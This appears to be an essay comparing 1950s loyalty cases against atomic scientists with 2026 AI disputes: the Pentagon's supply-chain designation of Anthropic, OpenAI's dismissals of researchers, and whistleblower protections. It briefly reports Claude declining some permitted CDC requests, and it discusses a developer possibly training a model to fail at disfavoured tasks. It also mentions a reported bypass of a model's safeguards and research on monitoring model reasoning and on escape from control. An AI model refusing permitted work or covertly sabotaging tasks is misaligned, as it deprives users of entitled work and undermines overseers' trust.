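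Contacts with Soviet scientists resumed too. In 1955 Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, which Pauling also signed. It led to the first Pugwash conference, in Canada in July 1957, where 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union, discussed fallout and arms control. Szilard, Weisskopf and Eugene Rabinowitch attended. HUAC had used Condon's friendliness toward Soviet science against him nine years earlier. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a critical study of Pugwash in 1961, but the meetings continued.

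That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Eisenhower wanted scientists close at hand. He appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser and moved a committee of outside scientists, including Bethe and Rabi, into the White House. In 1958 Bethe led a panel on whether the United States could detect secret Soviet tests, and that summer he took part in talks with Soviet experts in Geneva. Strauss and Teller opposed a test ban, and the President now had advisers of equal standing who could question their technical claims.

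But loyalty pressure had affected who could give this advice. Oppenheimer and Condon had no clearances, and Pauling was collecting signatures outside the government. Most of the scientists in the White House had kept their disagreements private or had gone back to weapons work after making them public. They were able critics, but no president heard from the others in the same way.

The Federation of American Scientists had also added a test ban treaty and a government arms control agency to its agenda by 1960, according to Daniel Singer in its *Public Interest Report* (2016). In the same issue, the physicist Freeman Dyson remembers a meeting in the early 1960s that "started predictably" with the test ban and members' ideas for making the public more enthusiastic about it.

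In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it the next month by 80 votes to 19. Scientists helped bring the treaty about by warning about fallout for years and working out how to detect violations. Other causes were the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and parents' worries about radioactivity in milk.

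The treaty was also much narrower than the international control the atomic scientists had asked for in 1945. It allowed underground tests and put no limit on the number of weapons. Between 1950 and 1957, when scientists' public opposition was weakest, the American stockpile had grown from about 300 nuclear weapons to more than 5,000.

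## Loyalty accusations against AI companies and researchers in 2026

Loyalty investigations in the 1950s mostly targeted individual scientists, but the best-documented case in American AI policy in 2026 concerned a company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns about the dangers of AI. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Such a finding means that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier's products from certain defense work. Anthropic challenged the decision in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

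### The contract dispute

According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself.

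In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

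The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and a commander cannot easily rely on a tool whose maker might object during an attack. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

The two sides could disagree without doubting each other's patriotism. When Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply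 Claude without the restrictions.

### From a contract to "betrayal"

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during a six-month phase-out.

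In a post about an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and "duplicity", and called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". He ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. He wrote that the Pentagon would move to "a better and more patriotic service".

Officials questioned Anthropic's allegiance in these posts, which makes the posts loyalty pressure rather than hard bargaining. A customer who only wanted different terms would not need to call the supplier unpatriotic.

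The written justification came afterwards. In a four-page memorandum dated March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and called the company "a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei about new contract language: "I think we are very close here."

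It is hard to see why Michael would be close to a contract with a company he believed might sabotage American forces. He may have thought the right contract would remove the danger, but the government later argued in court that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract said.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made his designation under two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued there over the designation under that statute, and in San Francisco over the other designation and the two posts.

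| | Judge Rita Lin, San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was Anthropic given a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
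| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judges in these cases considered the government's motive when applying the First Amendment. When applying the supply chain statutes, they considered whether Anthropic had to intend harm before officials could call it a risk.

Lin found that Anthropic's public statements had been a substantial reason for the punishment, so the government had to show that it would have done the same without them, not merely that it could have. She noted that the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael had also cited Anthropic's public statements in his memorandum. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

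Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same chronology. He mentioned Hegseth's "pungent statements" but thought the dispute was about the contract. In the passage that Reason published, Katsas wrote that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon had kept giving it work. Even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Amodei rejected the "all lawful uses" term.

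The timing of events does not show whether officials punished Amodei for speech or for the restrictions, because the Pentagon had tolerated both for about two years. In late February he refused the Pentagon's final demand and criticized it in the same public statement, so officials who punished him the next day could have been reacting to the refusal or the criticism.

The scope of the punishment is better evidence of retaliation. Hegseth's order would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized this boycott. Trump's order covered agencies with no military role, including the one that regulates housing finance. Losing a contract term cannot explain measures that broad, so Lin's finding of retaliation is convincing for both posts.

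The question is closer for the formal designations, which kept Claude out of defense work only. The Pentagon might have wanted a supplier without Amodei's two conditions even if nobody there had read his essays. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case. But Hegseth sent both notices on March 4, after a single dispute, so the two courts do disagree about why he designated Anthropic.

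### What Anthropic intended

The two statutes differ most in how they treat the supplier's intentions. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it feared foreign enemies would plant flaws in military systems. That statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or otherwise subvert it. Lin read it as covering covert, hostile acts. Because Anthropic had announced its restrictions and argued for them in meetings, she held that stubbornness could not make it an adversary.

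The 2018 statute covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, add malicious functions to it, or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority said Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain things. The judges added that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. They saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

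Under the majority's reading, the designation resembles the "security risk" label under Eisenhower's 1953 order, which officials could apply to an employee they thought loyal. It is not a finding of disloyalty, whatever Hegseth wrote in his post. The public may not notice the difference, because most people will hear an accusation when the government calls a company a national security risk. The company also loses the work, even if a court opinion praises its intentions.

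The majority's definition is also very broad, since every software company decides what its product will do. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The statute does require the agency head to find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The strength of this requirement depends on how strictly judges enforce it. When Lin applied a similar requirement in the older statute, she found that Hegseth had merely asserted there was no milder option, without any sign in the record that he had considered one.

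Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide whether it was retaliation.

### Could Anthropic sabotage Claude?

The courts also considered how much control Anthropic keeps over Claude after delivery. Michael mainly feared that the company could shut Claude down or change its behavior during a battle. Anthropic presented evidence that a deployed model does not change by itself, and that the company cannot alter it, switch it off or see what military users type. The government offered nothing to contradict this in San Francisco and stopped defending Michael's claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

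A second worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that Anthropic trains each new version and could in principle train one to fail at tasks it disapproves of. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account, says this possibility was enough for the appeals court to uphold the designation. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before using it, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. Tests can still miss a problem that appears only in rare situations. But every AI supplier trains its own models and could sabotage them in the same way.

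The government's best example of a refusal is also weak. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version instead of the government one. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

The government's remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. Officials are entitled to choose suppliers they trust, as Lin said, but they needed much better evidence to tell everyone else that Anthropic was an enemy.

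### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. The contract dispute had begun months earlier, and Hegseth had set his deadline on February 24, so the war did not cause the dispute. But preparing for war may have made officials less patient. Michael wrote his memorandum and Hegseth signed the determination in the first few days of fighting.

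One of Michael's complaints was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned Claude's use "during a time of active military operations". He was referring to a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a Pentagon software supplier. The remark cannot have been about the Iran war, because Amodei had assured the Pentagon before February 27 that Anthropic did not object to that use. It may have been about Venezuela. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro.

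The Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This suggests that commanders did not expect Claude to work against them. Hegseth had also required Anthropic to keep providing the service for up to six months, which would have been reckless if he thought sabotage likely. A Pentagon official could still say that using Claude in the war proves how dangerous it is to depend on a supplier that sets conditions.

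The war mattered more to the Washington court. On April 8 the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed possible financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

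Lin had reached the opposite result two weeks earlier, also during the war, when she blocked the posts and the other designation. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. In August she denied the government even a short delay because it had not identified any harm from obeying her first order for more than five months (National Law Review, 2026). That makes it hard to believe the wider measures were urgent.

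### Where the Anthropic case stood in November

Lin's judgment ended the contractor boycott and the orders that nine agencies had issued to carry out Trump's ban. It did not require anyone to buy from Anthropic. The Washington designation stayed in force, so companies still could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

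Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. This time he talked about its terms of service rather than betrayal, saying they prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, a longer list than the two uses described in either ruling.

The interview came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The company had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. Anthropic could survive this because most of its customers were outside the government, and it could pay for two lawsuits at once, advantages that an atomic scientist who lost his clearance usually lacked.

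The effect on other people's willingness to speak is less clear. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies said that punishing Anthropic would "chill" professional debate about the technology's risks. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. But people at OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, one of their employers' main competitors, so at least these employees had not been frightened into silence. As in the 1950s, people who decided to keep quiet filed no briefs, so they are hard to count.

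### The claim that opposition to AI serves China

Another accusation in 2026 was that Americans who opposed AI were helping China. Some members of Congress asked for investigations into opposition to data centers. People who live near a proposed data center often object to its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills. Researchers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are making a separate argument, and the requests from members of Congress are not evidence that officials were investigating those researchers.

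The Justice Department also issued a notice about foreign agents. It named no person or organization and affirmed the right to free speech. Officials can reasonably remind people of a disclosure law, but a general warning may make some lawful critics nervous because they cannot tell whether it is meant for them.

The main law on this subject, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, requires people to register if they do political work in the United States at the request or under the control of a foreign government or organization. Agreeing with a foreign government is not enough. Prosecutors ignored that distinction in 1951, when they charged the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois and four colleagues with failing to register. Their group had circulated the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to ban atomic weapons that came out of the Soviet-backed peace movement. The judge acquitted them because prosecutors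 had not shown that they had acted as anyone's agents.

Covert Chinese campaigns are real, and one shows why officials might worry about data centers. In 2022 the security company Mandiant reported that a network of fake accounts promoting Beijing's interests had criticized a rare earths plant that the Australian company Lynas planned to build in Texas. Some accounts posed as local residents worried about pollution. China dominates rare earth processing, so it had an interest in stopping a competitor. Mandiant found that few real people had responded.

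Suppose that 300 residents of a Virginia county oppose a data center because of their electricity bills, and an office in China creates 40 fake accounts that repeat the complaint. Investigators should expose the accounts, but the residents' bills would be the same without them. Before accusing a resident of working for China, an investigator would need evidence of control, such as a payment or an instruction. Accusing an AI researcher would require the same kind of evidence, and shared opinions are not enough.

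President Trump added to the suspicion with a social media post about traitors and leakers. A traitor serves an enemy, while a leaker may give a document to a newspaper because he thinks the public needs it. The leaker may have broken his contract or even the law, but the leak alone doesn't show which country he wants to help.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI also cited confidentiality when it dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled information. The three said this was a pretext. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring AI systems by reading the reasoning the systems write out before answering.

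By the company's account, this was a dispute between an employer and its staff about confidential material. A person can mishandle information through carelessness or a real disagreement about what the rules allow, without being disloyal to the United States. An AI company has good reason to enforce such rules, since a rival or a foreign government could use its technical secrets. If the researchers are right, OpenAI used the rules to remove people it wanted gone for another reason. That would be serious, but different from Hegseth accusing Anthropic of betrayal.

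Both sides could also be partly right. Oppenheimer had lied to security officers, and his opponents used the lie because they wanted him out of government. To tell whether something similar happened at OpenAI, an outside reviewer would need to know what each researcher did with the information, which rule that broke, and how the company treated other employees who did the same. The claim of pretext would be much stronger if colleagues who had never criticized the company kept their jobs after similar breaches, while OpenAI's own explanation would be the more likely one if it had regularly dismissed people for them.

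## What the atomic cases imply for AI researchers during a war

The 2026 disputes involved a company and three researchers who lost their jobs over confidential information. They don't show what would happen to an individual who publicly opposed American AI policy while the country was at war. The outcome would depend heavily on the person's citizenship and whether they held a security clearance.

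Suppose China attacks Taiwan and American forces join the island's defense. Ruth Hadley, Dennis Pruitt and Liu Wen work for an AI company in California that sells its models to the Pentagon. They publish a newspaper article asking American companies to pause training more powerful models until somebody knows how to control them. They use only public information. A senator calls the article a gift to Beijing and asks why the company employs them.

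### A citizen without a clearance

Hadley is an American citizen with no clearance, so officials have few ways to punish her directly. She has not urged anyone to break a law. Even if she had, the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* would let the government punish her for it only if she meant to provoke immediate illegal acts and was likely to succeed.

Hadley's employer is a bigger threat to her than the government is, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. California forbids employers from controlling their workers' political activities, and Hadley could cite that law if she were dismissed, but the company could reply that it dismissed her for campaigning against its main product.

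Her contract could also cause trouble. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law offered him little protection. Hadley might get less sympathetic coverage during a war. If even one paragraph of her article drew on unpublished test results, the company could sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

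### What whistleblower laws cover

Hadley would have more protection if she had written to the government instead of a newspaper. California passed a law on this, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | The federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies |
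| What danger they can report | A "specific and substantial" danger from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
| Who can receive the report | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people in the company | People inside and outside the company |
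| Status | In force | Pending |

Suppose Hadley's job is to test whether models can escape their developers' control, and that she reported alarming results to the Attorney General a month before the article appeared. SB 53 covers that report. If the company dismisses her, she has to show that the report contributed to its decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That standard is demanding, but the company could cite her article as a separate reason for the dismissal, so she could lose a case about a protected report because she had also spoken in public.

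Two exceptions in SB 53 matter more in wartime. A risk from the "lawful activity of the federal government" does not count as catastrophic, so an employee who feared what the Army was doing with a model might have no protection for reporting it. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and an AI developer.

SB 53 may not last in its present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026).

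Grassley tried to hurry the federal bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still pressing for additions to that bill in November. If neither version passes before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the protections under new Democratic majorities in both houses.

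Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal because many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal. An older federal statute already uses the bill's "substantial and specific" test but covers only government employees. Even if the bill passed, it might not help Hadley, because her article's call for a nationwide pause is a policy argument, and a court might not treat it as a disclosure of a particular danger.

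### A citizen with a clearance

Pruitt is a citizen too, but he tests models for an intelligence agency and needs a clearance to do it. The agency could suspend that clearance the day after the article appeared, and he would have to stop the work even if his company supported him.

He would have trouble getting a judge to review the decision because of the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State who lost his job when the Navy denied him a clearance. The justices held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not decide whether the Navy had judged him correctly. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (1987) gave the standard for his job as whether employing him was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", almost the same words Eisenhower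 had used in 1953.

Executive officials have since cited the ruling for much more than that, claiming broad and even unchecked control over secrets. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argues that the case was originally about what Congress had intended, but that the Court strayed into discussing the president's constitutional powers. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied *Egan* and ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who said his clearance had stalled because he had complained of disability discrimination (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026).

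*Egan* left federal employees some procedural rights. FEDweek lists notice of the reasons, a chance to inspect and reply to the relevant evidence, a written decision, and an appeal within the clearance system. Pruitt works for a contractor, but the order Eisenhower issued after *Greene v. McElroy* gives contractors' employees a hearing.

President Trump has taken clearances from critics without such steps. In 2018 he announced that he had revoked the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director. Goldberg discusses the revocation in the Yale Law Journal as an obvious case of retaliation. In a March 2025 memorandum, Trump revoked the clearances of 15 people, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented government whistleblowers. That August the administration revoked the clearances of another 37 people, all current or former national security officials, according to the Associated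 Press' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*.

Zaid sued, and in 2025 Judge Amir Ali of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government not to enforce the memorandum against him. Ali found that Zaid would probably succeed on several claims, including one of retaliation for his speech, but left officials free to revoke the clearance for independent reasons through normal agency procedures, Newsday reported. The Justice Department appealed and argued in its brief that the Constitution gives these decisions to the executive branch and that judges may not second-guess them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026). The appeals court heard the case on May 14, 2026, according to the Knight Institute, which supports Zaid, and had not ruled by late June.

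Zaid had an unusually strong case because Trump acted openly and gave him no individual review. An agency that wanted to punish Pruitt could be more careful. It could suspend his access during a review, using almost any pretext except the article. RAND lists the 13 guidelines that officials apply, which include allegiance, foreign influence and personal conduct. Pruitt wrote his article with a Chinese citizen, so officials could reasonably ask about that friendship. If his agreement with the agency required him to submit his writing for approval before publication and he hadn't, they could charge him with a real violation.

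Pruitt might win in the end, but his employer could easily give his project to someone else while he waited. The physicist Robert Vought had already taken another job by the time the AEC cleared him in 1949.

### A foreign national on a work visa

Liu is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, which ties his right to live in the United States to his job. He is the most exposed of the three, partly because officials could stop his work without mentioning the article.

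Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that an employer must apply for a separate license for each person. Officials study the person's resume for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Some exceptions help citizens of partner countries, but no comparable one covers citizens of China.

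This can affect AI researchers suddenly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that any foreign national, anywhere, would need a license to use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the requirement covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic said the department's letter gave no details of the security concern, though the company understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls on June 30. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

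Nothing suggests that officials were responding to anything an employee had said, so this was not loyalty pressure. But a similar order during the war would end Liu's research as surely as a loyalty case could. He would get no hearing, because nobody would have accused him of anything. He also wouldn't know whether his article had prompted the order, and neither would foreign colleagues who were thinking of writing similar articles.

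If the company then dismissed him, he would generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change his immigration status or leave. The State Department can also revoke visas directly. In March 2025 it revoked the student visa of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an article in the student newspaper about the university's response to the war in Gaza. The First Amendment also protects foreigners in the United States, but she had to assert her rights from a detention center, where immigration agents held her for about six weeks before a judge ordered her release.

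A formal declaration of war would make Liu an enemy alien, as Szilard was in 1942. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the president detain or deport citizens of a country at war with the United States. Congress has not declared war since 1942, but President Trump invoked the act in 2025 against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, claiming that they were invading the United States.

### How the position differs from the 1950s

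Most atomic scientists depended on the government for secret information or research money, whereas most leading AI researchers work for private companies. Hadley can therefore change employers without an official's approval, and a competitor may want her even if the Pentagon doesn't. But companies owe their employees much less procedural protection than loyalty boards owed scientists. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The executive had no right to a hearing before an outside board, even a flawed one, so outsiders have little evidence for judging whose account is right.

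The government can also pressure a researcher through her employer. A company that fears losing defense contracts might dismiss Hadley without any official asking it to, much as New York University withdrew its offer to Condon.

The heads of AI companies now warn about their own technology, but Groves and Strauss, who ran the atomic program, did not. It is harder to call Hadley disloyal for saying that AI could cause a catastrophe when Dario Amodei says so too. His warnings protect her less if she asks her own company to stop. After the June directive, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by law, but it also stood by its decision to release Fable. In a war, an executive could believe the technology is dangerous and still decide that China would be more dangerous with it. An employee who disagreed with him would then oppose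 both the company and the war effort.

Commercial secrecy restricts AI researchers less than atomic secrecy restricted physicists, but it may also keep test results from the government. No law makes AI research secret from the moment it exists, as the 1946 Act did for weapons data, and leaking a company's test results does not carry the penalties for giving away a bomb design. Outside scientists can test a model once it is on sale, while Szilard could never examine a hydrogen bomb. But the most worrying results may come from models that no outsider has seen. Truman could have told the public what his advisers thought of the Super in 1950, but a president today might not know what a company's tests had found, and so could neither publish the results nor correct an employee who exaggerated them.

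American AI depends heavily on immigrants. Just Security cites an estimate that in July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many have since become citizens, but a government that treated foreign birth as a risk could still frighten a large part of the field.

Loyalty pressure on AI researchers could strengthen China. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties. The United States sent him to China in 1955, and he went on to lead its missile program. Security officials could answer that a spy in an AI laboratory would do more damage, and do it sooner, than an unhappy researcher who went home.

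### Disputes over the comparison

AI researchers began comparing themselves with the atomic scientists years before the 2026 disputes. In 2015 Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied Szilard's attempts in the 1930s to keep chain reaction research secret, as a possible precedent for reducing AI risks. Christopher Nolan, who directed a film about Oppenheimer, said in 2023 that leading AI researchers had told him this was their "Oppenheimer moment".

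In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen used the history of the atomic scientists against AI researchers who warn of disaster. He repeated the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin, and suggested that these researchers are really boasting about their work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison between AI and the bomb. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they liken AI to electricity and the internet, which spread slowly and stayed under human control, and oppose policies modeled on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

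If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Hadley's warning is probably wrong. That would not make her disloyal, and she would face the same pressure either way. The State Department kept Pauling from his protein meeting because of his politics, regardless of whether he was right about fallout. But after Hiroshima nobody could doubt that atomic bombs worked, while no AI system has yet caused the sort of catastrophe that researchers fear. Officials in a war could therefore dismiss the warning as speculation, as Andreessen does, and look for some other motive behind it.

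### Lessons from the cases, and objections to them

Szilard could keep warning people after 1946 partly because the AEC had no clearance to take from him. Governments and foundations could put some AI researchers in a similar position by funding independent laboratories that test powerful models without classified contracts. But his independence reduced his influence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that federal hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring in outside AI experts during a national security crisis. If every critic stayed outside government, it might have none to consult when the war began. Some need to be inside, as Bethe was when he led the 1958 panel on detecting Soviet tests.

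Oppenheimer's case is the main argument for a rule that bars officials from using a scientist's policy advice as evidence in clearance decisions. Even Murray, who called Oppenheimer disloyal, thought the Gray Board was wrong to hold his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb against him. Borden would have objected that a foreign agent can do more harm by giving bad advice than by stealing documents. The rule could allow for this by letting officials consider a scientist's advice once they have separate evidence of foreign direction, such as a payment.

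Stopping officials from acting on one ground and writing down another would be harder. Nichols dropped the complaint about Oppenheimer's enthusiasm and still recommended against him. After *Egan*, a court might not examine whether the stated reason was the real one, so Congress would probably have to provide for that review. Goldberg cites the lawyer Kel McClanahan's argument that *Egan* leaves Congress free to provide it. Judges have been more willing to make agencies obey their own procedures. In July 2026 a federal appeals court held that the CIA could not ignore its own rules on reassignment and appeal when dismissing officers who had worked on diversity programs, according to Law&Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*.

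Oppenheimer also gave his opponents their best evidence when he lied to Colonel Pash about Chevalier. AI researchers who expect hostile questions should answer security officers truthfully, and lying to a federal investigator is usually a crime. But honest answers can hurt other people, as Oppenheimer's testimony hurt Bernard Peters. If an investigator asked Pruitt which colleagues had helped with the article, a truthful answer would give the agency a list of people to investigate. He could openly refuse, as Pauling did when senators wanted the names of his helpers. But Pauling had no clearance to lose, and officials can withdraw the clearance of someone who won't cooperate. Pruitt might have to give up his access to protect his colleagues, and if he lied instead, he could lose his access and still fail to protect them.

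Scientific societies quickly defended Condon in 1948 but gave no public help to Rossi Lomanitz. Liu would need help more than a famous laboratory head would. Researchers could agree in peacetime to ask for written charges, the evidence and a hearing whenever any colleague loses work after giving a public warning.

Researchers who defend an accused colleague might be defending a spy. If the FBI had announced in 1951 that it suspected Theodore Hall, he would have looked like one more young physicist in trouble for his politics, but he had in fact given bomb secrets to Moscow. His colleagues would have avoided vouching for a spy if they had asked only for a fair procedure. Asking for a fair procedure would not be enough to help Liu, though, if an export order applied to everyone of his nationality. His colleagues would have to argue that the order itself was wrong, and they might not be allowed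 to know the reasons for it.

Szilard's petition of July 1945 shows why researchers need a way to reach decision makers before a crisis starts. The Army had no deadline for forwarding it and did not have to tell Szilard what happened to it. California's SB 53 does better on both points. Large AI developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and must update each person who files a report every month. They must also show the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter.

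Official channels can also keep dissent private without answering it. Under California law, the Attorney General may pass employees' reports to other officials but does not have to. Congress could give employees the right to take a report to one of its committees if nobody answers within 30 days. The Pentagon would object that this could spread military secrets during a war, which is a good reason to choose the committee and get its staff security clearances beforehand.
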